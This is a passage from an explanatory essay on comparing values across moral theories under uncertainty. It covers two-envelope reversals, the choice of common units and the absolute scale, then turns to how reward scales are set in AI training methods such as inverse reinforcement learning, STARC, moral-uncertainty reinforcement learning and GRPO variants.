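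MacAskill and colleagues find it more natural to hold the value of a life fixed, but suggest that Doug divide his credence between that comparison and one that fixes the badness of the lie. On the second comparison, lying gains 9.99 on utilitarianism and loses 0.01 on absolutism. He should therefore lie as long as his credence in utilitarianism on that scale is more than 1/999 of his credence in absolutism.

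### Two elephants and two envelopes

Tomasik traces these reversals to the kind of calculation behind the two-envelopes puzzle. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and someone who has picked one may swap. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much as theirs, so its expected value appears to be 1/2·1/2 + 1/2·2 = 1.25 times what they have. But after swapping, they could use the same reasoning to justify swapping back.

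Shiller explains that the mistake is treating "what they have" as a fixed unit. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, a person who doubles their money by swapping gains $10, and a person who halves it loses $10, so the expected gain from swapping is zero.

In Tomasik's moral version, someone can spare either one human or two elephants some pain. They give equal credence to the view that all three count equally and the view that moral weight is proportional to brain size. The example uses an old estimate that an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. Helping the elephants is therefore worth either 2 or 1/2 times as much as helping the human, which averages 1.25. Helping the human is worth either 1/2 or 2 times as much as helping the elephants, which also averages 1.25. So each choice looks better when the other is the unit.

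According to Tomasik, this puzzle has a solution if the uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose a single utility function measures how fast neurons fire in the brain's pleasure centres. Researchers have measured this in humans and set the human's value at 1, but they don't know whether two happy elephants would score 1/2 or 2. If both scores are equally likely, the elephants' expected value is 1.25. Because the human's value is known, it would not be equally good to fix the elephants' value instead and calculate the human's expected value.

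If the uncertainty is about values, each hypothesis has its own utility function and no measurement connects them. With the original numbers, creating a happy human scores 1 and creating two happy elephants scores 1.25. Multiplying the brain-size function by 1,000 changes no preference on that hypothesis, but it raises the human's score to 500.5 and the elephants' to 251. Tomasik concludes that people shouldn't average moral weights. Someone who thinks a chicken counts for either 2/3 or 1/10 as much as a human can't take the average of about 0.38, because that number assumes humans have the same value on both views.

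A person who cares about both brain size and the number of animals can avoid the problem by settling on a fixed trade-off between them, which gives a single utility function. If they become unsure about the trade-off, the problem returns.

Even when a ratio is factual, we can't tell from it alone which estimate to change. In an example from Shiller, a donor learns that a tuberculosis charity is either ten times as effective as a charity that removes lead, or half as effective. If the donor already knows that the tuberculosis charity does 10 units of good per donation, the lead charity does either 1 or 20, for an average of 10.5, so the lead charity is slightly better on average. If they know instead that the lead charity does 1 unit, the tuberculosis charity does either 10 or 0.5, for an average of 5.25, so the tuberculosis charity is much better on average. The donor can look for evidence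 about each charity's results. To solve the moral problem in the same way, we would need something whose value we know independently of the competing theories.

### Units based on direct experience

Shiller argues that human welfare supplies the common unit. Shiller's reason is that people know from experience how much a pricked finger hurts, and discovering how the number of neurons relates to suffering wouldn't make it hurt more or less. When people learn something new about the ratio between human and elephant suffering, they should therefore change their estimate for elephants, which in Tomasik's example means helping the elephants. The research organization Rethink Priorities also used human welfare as the unit in its Moral Weights Project, which estimated how much various farmed animals can suffer or enjoy their lives compared with humans. Every theory in the project gives human welfare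 capacity the value 1 and non-existence the value 0.

This reply relies on the project's assumption that only pleasure and pain matter. Under that assumption, the project's theories mostly disagree about a factual question, which is how brain size or behaviour indicates what an animal feels. Tomasik and Carl Shulman respond that which states count as suffering is partly a moral question. If so, introspection can't fix the unit, because we could know exactly how a pain feels without knowing how much it matters. Shiller finds their view more plausible for insects than for chickens.

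The choice of human welfare could also seem biased. A commenter on Shiller's post imagines a human and an alien who each need to rescue one of two companions, one human and one alien. Both think moral worth is proportional to neuron count, and each gives the other species a 25% chance of having a tenth as many neurons as their own, a 50% chance of having the same number and a 25% chance of having ten times as many. The human calculates that an alien is worth 0.025 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.025 humans, and the alien calculates that a human is worth 3.025 aliens. So the human would rescue the alien companion and the alien would rescue the human one, which looks like a mistake when their situations are exactly alike.

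Lukas Finnveden turns this into a money pump. Someone who has lost all memory of their experiences has no reason to favour either species, so they would accept a penny to help a human instead of an alien. Once they feel pleasure and pain again, they make human welfare the unit, conclude that aliens are worth more on average, and pay two pennies to switch back, so they lose a penny overall whatever their experiences turn out to be like.

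Shiller replies that this person's beliefs must have been unusual from the start. Suppose that however valuable human experience turns out to be, alien experience is equally likely to be worth half or twice as much. If human experience has a highest possible value, the highest possible value for alien experience must be twice that. The person should then have favoured the alien even before regaining their memory, and would have refused the first switch. The only alternative is to give every particular value a probability of zero, which causes other problems in decision theory.

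This answers the charge of a guaranteed loss, but it also limits the use of human welfare as a unit. We need evidence before assuming that the odds on the ratio stay the same whatever our own experience is like, because that is a substantial claim about the other species.

Michael St. Jules adds that people are never in the position of Finnveden's amnesiac, because they understand suffering through their own. He accepts that an AI could be in that position, and would then need a method that doesn't rely on common units.

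Direct experience also gives people more than one possible unit. Someone may know what both pain and disappointment feel like but be unsure whether a particular disappointment matters half or twice as much as a particular pain. They face the two-elephants calculation again, and knowing both experiences equally well gives them no reason to hold the value of one fixed instead of the other.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, argues that comparisons between hypotheses are justified when an agent builds all of them in the same unit. In the paper's example, Inti wants to eat a fish but has conflicting intuitions about whether animal suffering matters. If it hardly matters, she rates eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. She then uses the same unit to rate the options as if animal suffering mattered as much as human suffering. Avoiding the fish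 is still −1, for the frustration of missing the meal, but eating it is now −6. At equal credences, eating it averages −2.5 and avoiding it averages −1, so she avoids it.

Extani has the same question about fish, but his doubt comes from reading two philosophers, Peter Singer and W. D. Ross. Even if he found a utility function in each of their writings, he would have no reason to think they had used the same unit. Aboodi suspects this is usually the case when people's uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts.

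### Total and average utilitarianism

Two theories can share a good and still disagree about how its value depends on circumstances. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Sepielli's suggestion that a few precisely described acts could define the unit of value, as a metal prototype once defined the kilogram. Theories disagree too much about most acts for this to work, but one person enjoying a cup of tea seems uncontroversial. On total utilitarianism, the tea adds the same value however many people exist. On average utilitarianism, it adds less value in a larger population, because the same pleasure raises the average by less. We can therefore give the tea the same value on both theories only by choosing a population size.

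If we choose a population of n people, the mixture is

U = p·(average welfare) + (1 − p)·(total welfare)/n,

where p is the credence in the average view. Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the average starts at 1, it falls by 0.5 while the total rises by 6 billion. The agent rejects the policy when 0.5·p is greater than (1 − p)·6 billion/n.

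| Population at which the theories agree | Credence in the average view needed to reject the policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999999917% |
| 6 billion | 67% |
| 24 billion | 33% |
| 1 trillion | 1.2% |

Hedden equates one unit of total happiness with one unit of average happiness, as in the first row, and calls the result crazy. The rows for 6 billion and 24 billion look much more sensible. But Hedden argues that no choice of numbers solves the problem, because for any given fall in average happiness, the average view determines the choice if the population increase is small enough, and the total view does if it is large enough. Even if the theories agree at 6 billion people, the agent would accept a population of 6 trillion at half the average happiness unless it was more than 99.9% confident in the average view.

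Making the theories agree at whatever the current population is can lead an agent in circles. Suppose a planner with equal credence in both views is designing a future settlement, and uses the number of people in its current plan as n. Starting from a plan for 6 billion people with an average welfare of 1, it considers 24 billion with an average of 0.5. After weighting by credence, the change is worth −0.25 on the average view and +0.5 on the total view, so the planner makes it. With n now at 24 billion, going back is worth +0.25 on the average view and −0.125 on the total view, so the planner reverts. The same happens at any credence between 1/3 and 2/3. To avoid this, the planner needs a fixed n, which neither theory supplies.

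MacAskill and colleagues don't think a comparison is wrong just because it lets one theory dominate. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That possibility would have dominated any calculation about whether to go ahead, but this was no reason to treat the end of life on Earth as a smaller loss. Likewise, if more really is at stake according to one moral theory, that theory should have more influence.

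This is a good reply when we have an independent reason to think the stakes are larger. The destruction of the Earth would be a catastrophe by everyone's values, whether or not Teller's hypothesis was likely. But for the average and total views, the size of the stakes depends on n, the number we are trying to choose.

### The geometric mean

Many of these reversals arise because the arithmetic mean of a set of ratios depends on which quantity is the numerator. The geometric mean doesn't have this problem. For two equally likely exchange rates, it is the square root of their product. If a human is worth 1 or 1,000,000 chickens, the geometric mean is 1,000 chickens per human. If we invert the rates to 1 or 0.000001 humans per chicken, the geometric mean is 0.001 humans per chicken, which is the same exchange rate. In Tomasik's example, the geometric mean of 2 and 1/2 is 1, so helping the human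 and helping the elephants are equally good.

With unequal credences, we raise each rate to the power of its credence and multiply the results. The resulting rates are also consistent across goods. If B is worth 10 of A and C is worth 10 of B by their geometric means, then C is worth 100 of A by the same method.

But this method can reject an option that every hypothesis favours. Suppose three goods are worth (1, 1, 1) on one hypothesis and (1, 100, 10,000) on another, with equal credences, so the geometric means are (1, 10, 100). The agent can give up 20 units of the second good to gain 50 units of the first and 1 unit of the third.

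| Values of the three goods | Gain | Loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 50 + 1 = 51 | 20 | +31 |
| (1, 100, 10,000) | 50 + 10,000 = 10,050 | 2,000 | +8,050 |
| Geometric means: (1, 10, 100) | 50 + 100 = 150 | 200 | −50 |

The trade is better on both hypotheses, yet the agent refuses it. An agent that maximized a weighted sum with positive weights would never do so. Any weighted sum of the two functions that gives the first good a value of 1 and the second a value of 10 must give the third a value of 910, but the geometric mean gives it only 100. The conflict requires at least three goods, because with two, a weighted sum can produce any exchange rate that lies between the two hypotheses' rates.

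The geometric mean also depends on how we divide outcomes into goods. If we treat the 50 units of the first good and the 1 unit of the third as a single package, its value is 51 or 10,050, with a geometric mean of about 716. The 20 units of the second good are worth 20 or 2,000, with a geometric mean of 200, so the agent now accepts the trade.

Zero and negative values cause further problems. If the agent has even a 1% credence that chickens have no value, the geometric mean gives them no value. If something is good on one hypothesis and bad on another, one of the values is negative and the method gives no usable answer.

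A commenter in *Is the two-envelope problem, as you understand it, a problem for anything* points out that the median also avoids the original reversal, because inverting every ratio also inverts the median. But median exchange rates can be inconsistent when there are more than two goods. Suppose A, B and C are worth (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 10) and (1, 10, 10) under three equally likely hypotheses. The median value of B is 1 unit of A, and the median value of C is 1 unit of B, but the median value of C is 10 units of A. An agent using these rates would trade a unit of C for a unit of B, and then that for a unit of A, even though it values C at ten times as much as A.

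### An absolute scale of value

All these methods start from the hypotheses' relative valuations and try to build a common unit from them. MacAskill and colleagues instead propose that value may already have an absolute scale, much as mass does. In the metaphysics of quantity, comparativists hold that the basic facts about mass are relations, such as one object being twice as heavy as another. Absolutists hold that each object has its own amount of mass, and that these amounts explain the relations. Only absolutists can distinguish our world from one in which everything has twice the mass. Similarly, if each option has its own amount of choiceworthiness, two theories can rank all lotteries identically while one has twice as much at stake as the other. MacAskill and colleagues call the theory with the larger stakes an amplified version of the other.

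They illustrate this with Sophie, who values everyone's welfare but gives extra value to that of her family and friends. She then comes to believe that everyone counts equally. She might think that personal relationships add no value, so that her family matters only as much as she had thought strangers did. Or she might think that she stands in a morally important relationship to everyone, so that strangers matter as much as she had thought her family did. If she were certain of her new view, she would make the same choices either way. But it seems fitting for her to feel disappointed on the first view and newly connected to strangers on the second.

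Their other example is Meursault, who gradually becomes a nihilist. He stops valuing art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. A natural description is that he thinks less and less is at stake. Range normalization instead implies that each loss makes his remaining values more important, because the total stakes stay the same until the last step, when they disappear all at once.

An absolute scale turns the problem of finding an exchange rate into one of assigning credences. Suppose an agent gives a credence of p_i to theories with the preferences of v_i, and divides it among amplified versions k·v_i with probabilities q_k. Their combined contribution to the mixture is

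p_i·(sum of q_k·k)·v_i.

The sum in brackets is the mean amplification, so it replaces the scale factor a_i. An agent undecided between scale factors of 1 and 5 therefore behaved as if the factor were 3.

Because of this, uncertainty about a theory's scale tends to increase its influence. If an agent thinks a theory's amplification is equally likely to be 10 or 1/10, the mean is 5.05. If it is equally likely to be 1,000 or 1/1,000, the mean is about 500, although the agent has only become less sure how the theory compares with the others and has learned nothing that favours it. The two-envelopes problem also returns, because if the agent knows only that one theory is amplified by 10 or 1/10 relative to another, it can hold either theory's scale fixed and give the other a mean amplification of 5.05.

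The mean amplification may not be finite. Suppose the amplification is 2^n with probability 2^−n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Each possibility adds 2^n·2^−n = 1 to the mean, so the sum grows without limit. The theory then outweighs any rival with a finite scale factor, however small the agent's credence in the theory. If two opposed theories both have such a distribution, the mixture is undefined.

Capping the amplification avoids the infinity but makes the result depend on the cap. If we replace every amplification above 2^10 with 2^10, the mean is 11, and if we raise the cap to 2^100, the mean is 101. This difference comes from possibilities with a combined probability of less than one in a thousand, and nobody has firm credences about them.

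### What could distinguish a theory from its twin?

Multiplying all of a theory's values by a positive constant k leaves its preferences unchanged, so the theory and its amplified version recommend the same choices. The difference between them matters only when an agent weighs the theory against others.

MacAskill and colleagues offer other ways to tell the twins apart. The two versions of Sophie's new view differ in how they explain why saving a life is good, in which parts they share with her old view, and in which feelings they make fitting. She may also have better evidence for one than the other. If she has some credence in a rival moral theory, the amplified version should influence her actions more.

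The last of these differences can't help someone find the exchange rate, since they would already need the rate to work out how much influence the theory should have. The others are more useful, but mostly because Sophie can use her old view as a reference. She holds either the value of strangers or the value of her family fixed, which is calibration on a shared good. Without a common starting point, it is unclear what could count as evidence that a theory is amplified by 3 rather than 30.

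MacAskill and colleagues accept that the absolute scale explains what makes a comparison true, but not how to find out which comparisons are true. They advise distributing credence over the versions of a theory as people do over moral theories generally, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. For example, few people would take seriously a version of prioritarianism on which a healthy year for a typical person in a rich country matters a million times as much as it does on utilitarianism. Most would have much more credence in versions on which it matters about as much. This excludes extreme rates, but a heavy tail of small credences could still determine the mean.

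The proposal also requires the controversial metaphysical claims that moral facts exist and that amounts of choiceworthiness are real properties, not just summaries of how options compare, as comparativism holds. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that an agent should keep some credence in comparativism, and that theories based on it may not be comparable with theories on the absolute scale.

Tarsney raised the possibility that two people could have the same credences, except that every theory one of them considers is an amplified version of the other's. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this is possible, and reply that the amounts of value in the actual world help determine which theories a person has in mind. The difference doesn't affect decisions, because multiplying all the theories' values by the same factor leaves the exchange rates between them unchanged.

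### The case for scepticism

According to MacAskill and colleagues, James Hudson and Edward Gracely deny that value differences are ever comparable across theories, while John Broome thinks they almost never are. Hedden argues that the search for a theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty will fail.

The sceptics' most general argument is that a theory's numbers get their meaning only from its ranking of lotteries, which leaves the unit arbitrary. So if a moral theory is only such a ranking, comparing the units of two theories is meaningless.

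Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only virtue does. Neither theory has an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because each gives one of them no value.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that this argument would also rule out comparisons that everyone understands, such as the claim that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if animals have the same rights as humans. Another example is the claim that someone used to think stealing from large companies was only slightly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A sceptic could say that this second claim describes where theft comes in that person's ranking of wrongs. But rankings alone wouldn't explain why it seems sensible to avoid factory-farmed chicken for someone who thinks that eating it is probably fine but might be seriously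 wrong.

They think the sceptics wrongly assume that a theory is only a ranking. A theory may also explain why things are valuable, and two theories can share part of that explanation. This argument is convincing for theories that differ on a single point, such as Susan's. It is much less convincing for Carr's example, where happiness and virtue have nothing in common. There, the absolute scale supplies a fact that nobody knows how to discover.

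Hedden's second argument doesn't depend on units. People need a theory of what to do under factual uncertainty because some facts are impossible to find out and blameless ignorance of them is an excuse. Moral truths are in principle accessible to anyone who reflects, and ignorance of them arguably excuses nobody. But even if this is right about blame, a person who has reflected and is still unsure has to decide how to act.

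Carr, who is more optimistic than the sceptics, calls the missing exchange rate the "easy problem" and lists several proposed solutions, each of which faces serious objections. In an earlier paper, *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), she tried to avoid comparing theories by assigning credences directly to the possible values of each option. Aboodi answers that this doesn't produce a common unit. Even if Extani ignored the theories and considered only the two functions he found in the philosophers' writings, he would still need an exchange rate between them.

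Carr's "hard problem" concerns theories that appear to rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. She doubts that many plausible theories are like this. Such a theory could rank donating $5,000 to a malaria charity above donating $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but, absurdly, it couldn't count the bombing as much worse than either donation.

Carr suggests that these theories have imprecise values instead. Chile spans a range of latitudes, so no single number is its latitude. Similarly, the value of an option according to a theory may be a range of numbers, with no exact value to discover. If comparisons between theories can also be imprecise, two theories can be comparable without having an exact exchange rate. The range of possible rates might be narrow between hedonism and a theory that adds autonomy to it. Between a theory that values only happiness and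 one that values only virtue, the range might include every positive number.

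## What sets the scale in AI systems that learn or combine rewards?

Engineers who combine reward functions have to use some exchange rate between them, whether or not a correct one exists. If they don't choose a rate deliberately, the functions' existing scales determine it. Those scales may come from observed behaviour, a model of human error, a normalization rule, or a number a programmer typed in.

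### What behaviour reveals about a reward function

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an expert and infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. The program can't determine the function's scale from optimal behaviour, because multiplying every reward by a positive number c also multiplies every policy's expected total reward by c, so the best policy stays the best. Someone who always cleans the kitchen before the bedroom may value the clean rooms at 2 and 1 or at 200 and 100, and will behave the same way in both cases.

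*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function. It treats a data source as a function that takes the true reward function and returns what a learner would observe with unlimited data. If two reward functions lead to the same observations, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. The table shows which sources fix the scale, where a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions.

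| What the learner observes | Does it fix the scale? |
|---|---|
| Optimal policies | No |
| Error-free rankings of trajectories | No |
| Preferences over lotteries of trajectories | No |
| The numerical total reward of each trajectory | Yes |
| Choices with random errors of a known kind and size | Yes |

Error-free rankings of trajectories can leave much more than the scale of the rewards undetermined. In some environments, the same rankings fit any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. But by the von Neumann–Morgenstern uniqueness theorem, preferences over lotteries determine each trajectory's total reward up to a positive factor and an added constant.

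Whether the missing scale matters depends on how engineers use the reward function. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward function leads to the same result. An engineer who only wants the optimal policy for a single learned function can therefore ignore its scale. Scale does matter when optimizing p_1·R_1 + p_2·R_2, because rescaling R_1 alone may change the optimal policy.

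They also prove that two data sources together can provide more information than either does alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. Combining them doesn't fix the scale if both sources leave it free, because 10·R then fits the combined data as well as R does.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses a system whose two reward functions had very different scales. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The game's reward function gave 10 for eating a dot and 200 for eating a frightened ghost. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a second function from demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted, and on this function eating a ghost was worth about −0.97. If we add the two functions, eating a frightened ghost is worth about 199. If we first multiply the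 learned function by 1,000, it is worth about −770. Demonstrations of optimal play would fit the learned function equally well at either scale.

Noothigattu and colleagues trained a separate policy on each function instead of adding the functions, and used a third algorithm to select which policy to follow at each moment. The designers still had to set an adjustable parameter that controlled the trade-off between avoiding ghosts and scoring points, which an exchange rate between the functions would have determined.

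People's mistakes can supply a scale, but only if we assume how error-prone they are. In the usual model, called Boltzmann or softmax choice, the odds of choosing one option over another are e^(α·d), where d is the difference in utility and α is the person's sensitivity to such differences. If someone picks the better option 73% of the time, α·d is about 1, so d is 1 if α is 1 and 0.1 if α is 10. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, uses this model to measure how closely the choices of two older language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, follow expected utility. Multiplying every utility by 10 and dividing α by 10 leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so Helzner fixes the scale by giving the worst consequence a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Helzner also warns against comparing sensitivities between experiments with different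 sets of consequences. Skalse and colleagues take α as given, and note that many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of utility differences. Reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry model set α to 1, so one unit of reward is the difference at which people choose the better response 73% of the time. If people judged one subject carefully and another in a hurry, the reward differences would look larger for the first, even if the stakes were the same.

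### Measuring distance without a scale

Engineers sometimes want to remove the scale, for example when measuring how close a learned reward function is to the true one. The values of R and 10·R can be far apart, but the same behaviour is optimal under both. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced a distance called EPIC, which first converts both functions to a standard form that removes potential shaping and constants. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them and sets the distance to √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying either function by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so R and 10·R are at distance 0, while R and −R are at distance 1.

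Calculating a correlation requires dividing each function by its standard deviation, so EPIC includes variance normalization. The standard deviation depends on a coverage distribution, which weights each possible transition between states. The researcher has to choose this distribution, just as MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had to choose a measure over options.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the method. A STARC distance also starts by putting each function into a standard form. It then divides each function by its norm, a measure of size that doubles when the function doubles, and compares the results. Researchers can use any norm, including the gap between the expected totals of the best and worst policies, which gives range normalization. Every STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and any two STARC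 distances agree to within a constant factor.

That agreement is useful for comparing functions but isn't enough for averaging them. Suppose an agent can take four actions, worth (3, −1, −1, −1) on one hypothesis and (−1, −1, 1, 1) on another. With equal credences, the first action wins if the exchange rate a_2/a_1 is below 2, and the last two win if it is above 2.

| Norm | Size of first function | Size of second function | Exchange rate | Choice |
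|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | First action |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 3.46 | 2 | 1.73 | First action |
| Gap between best and worst | 4 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 | 3 | Third or fourth action |

Skalse and colleagues compared the norms by how well the resulting distances predicted regret, the loss from optimizing one reward function when the other is correct. They tested 49,152 pairs of functions in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778. A STARC distance with the same norm reached 0.856, and changing its norm to the sum of absolute values raised this to 0.873. With one other choice of norms, EPIC's correlation fell to 0.052.

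These are good reasons for choosing a norm to predict regret, but they don't support using it as an exchange rate between hypotheses. STARC's guarantees express regret as a fraction of the range of the true function, so a small distance ensures that an agent loses only a small fraction of what it could have achieved on that function. It doesn't determine how a 1% loss on one hypothesis compares with a 1% loss on another.

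### A moral penalty of 1 or 10

In their 2021 machine learning conference paper *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman showed how an arbitrary scale can change a trained agent's behaviour. They built small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a trolley is heading for X people and the agent can divert it toward a single bystander by standing on a switch. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so switching is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −X. Deontology counts only the harm the agent causes, so doing nothing is worth 0 and switching is worth a negative amount, which the researchers set at −1 in one version and −10 in another. Both versions represent the same deontological preferences.

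Let p be the agent's credence in utilitarianism. Switching is then worth −p − (1 − p)·d and doing nothing is worth −p·X, so the agent switches when

p > d/(X − 1 + d).

| People on the track | Credence needed with a penalty of −1 | Credence needed with a penalty of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

With five people on the track and equal credence in the two theories, the agent saves them if the programmer wrote −1 and lets the trolley hit them if the programmer wrote −10.

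They also trained an agent that uses variance normalization. For each theory, this agent estimates the expected future value of every action, then divides the estimates by a standard deviation measuring how much they typically vary between actions, over all the states it visits. Changing the penalty from −1 to −10 therefore had no effect on its behaviour.

The exchange rate now depends on the situations the agent meets in training. If we simplify each episode to a single choice, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10 as in the experiment, the standard deviation is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology with a penalty of −1. Breaking the deontological rule therefore counts as much as harming 5.2 people, and with five people on the track the agent switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.57. If the designers had included larger accidents, with X ranging from 1 to 100,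 breaking the rule would count as much as harming 57 people, and the agent would switch only if its credence were above 0.93.

The normalized agent's behavior also changed when it was given an option it never chose. In one version of the grid world, the agent could trigger a "doomsday" worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. With this option available, in many cases it did nothing where it had previously switched. Doomsday increases the spread of utilitarian values much more than that of deontological ones, so normalization reduces the weight of the utilitarian case for switching. In the simplified version, it raises the threshold for saving five people from 0.57 to 0.89. Ecoffet and Lehman note that designers could remove the doomsday option here because it is worse on both theories, but they don't see how to extend this to more complicated cases.

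They also tested Nash voting, which avoids this problem. Each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode, and the agent weights the votes by its credences. Each theory has a voting policy trained to get the best results by that theory's standards. Rescaling a theory doesn't increase its budget, and adding doomsday made no difference. But when an episode contained only one decision, both policies used all their votes on it, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. The agent became somewhat more sensitive to the stakes when each episode contained two dilemmas, because a policy could then save votes for the second.

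Nash voting also had trouble with compromises. In another dilemma, the agent could stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, divert it toward two people, or do nothing. Pushing the man was best on utilitarianism and worst on deontology, and doing nothing was best on deontology. Diverting the trolley was an obvious compromise. The agent using variance normalization often chose it when the credences were similar, but the agent using Nash voting essentially never did.

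### Training language models on several rewards

Developers face a similar problem when they train a language model to be accurate, brief and well formatted at the same time. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a program scores them. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. How strongly it does this for each response depends on the response's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

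The simplest way to handle several rewards is to add them up, perhaps with weights, and then calculate the advantage of the total. Dividing the total by its standard deviation rescales every reward by the same factor, so the exchange rates between rewards depend only on their original scales and the developer's weights.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that when rewards are added before the advantage is calculated, the reward with the largest spread dominates training. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. Their method, MO-GRPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward before adding, which makes both correlations about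 0.71. They prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not affect how the method ranks responses.

The method was tested on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the results with translations the original model produced before this training.

| Model | Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Share of comparisons won |
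|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

GRPO made all three models' translations more readable and less accurate. Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One of its outputs was in English and had a readability score of 0.99.

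In another experiment, an agent chose between 50 options, and three rewards gave each option nearly the same value on average. The rewards differed mainly in their random noise, which had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards, while MO-GRPO learned from all three. Dividing each reward by its spread makes sense here because most of the spread in the first reward was noise. But the same rule also shrinks a reward that varies widely, even when it does so because the responses differ in value.

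*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to normalize each reward separately. Suppose a model writes two responses, and each can pass or fail two tests. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better response passes both. Separate normalization doubles the advantages in the second case, so training pushes harder toward the response that passed both tests. GDPO then rescales all the combined advantages in a training batch, which keeps them from growing as developers add rewards but doesn't change the exchange rates between rewards.

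In experiments at the chip company NVIDIA, models trained with GDPO did better than those trained with GRPO at mathematics, programming and using software tools. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GDPO raised the accuracy of two small models by up to 6.3% and 2.3% over GRPO, while keeping more of their answers short. Other developers have since adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for image generators. *Decomposer* (2026), which converts music into computer programs, uses it because high-variance rewards can otherwise dominate despite the weights.

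Both methods recalculate the exchange rates for every prompt, so they are narrow rules like Lockhart's. Suppose a model writes eight responses, of which four are correct and seven have the right format. If each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and about 0.33 for format. With equal weights, the right format is worth about 1.5 times as much as the right answer. A wrong answer in the right format therefore gets a higher advantage than a correct answer in the wrong format, although the two would tie if we added the original rewards. They would also tie after normalization if only four responses had the right format. So good formatting becomes more valuable as the model gets better at it, although the developer's priorities haven't changed.

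Developers can multiply the normalized advantages by weights to express their priorities. But Liu and colleagues found that if one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights are. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold was more reliable. For example, the model could earn a reward for brevity only if its answer is correct.

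The table compares the exchange rates between two rewards that these procedures imply. The developer's weights are w_1 and w_2, and σ_1 and σ_2 are the standard deviations of the rewards among the responses to a prompt.

| Procedure | Exchange rate a_2/a_1 | Main justification |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on a weighted sum | w_2/w_1 | Simplicity |
| MO-GRPO | σ_1/σ_2 | Proofs about scale and influence, and better translations |
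| GDPO | (w_2·σ_1)/(w_1·σ_2) | A more precise training signal and better test results |
| GDPO with a conditional reward | 0 until the first reward reaches its threshold | Better results on the objective with priority |

Ichihara and colleagues have a principled argument for ignoring the units, since developers often don't know what scale a reward model uses. They also want every reward to contribute equally. They prove that MO-GRPO achieves this, but not that rewards should contribute equally. A translator of legal contracts, for example, might care far more about accuracy than readability. Liu and colleagues justify their method by the precision of the training signal and their test results, and don't argue that an equal spread reflects how much each reward matters.

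A conditional reward resembles a strict ranking of objectives. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss agents by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that maximize the most important value first and use the next only to choose among the policies that remain. This strict ranking needs no exchange rates, but it fixes the order of importance for every situation. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the order can depend on the circumstances, since a child's welfare outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner when the child is drowning, but a promise may matter more in other cases. They also doubt that moral reasons are just numbers that we can always add up.

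### Combining objectives and averaging hypotheses

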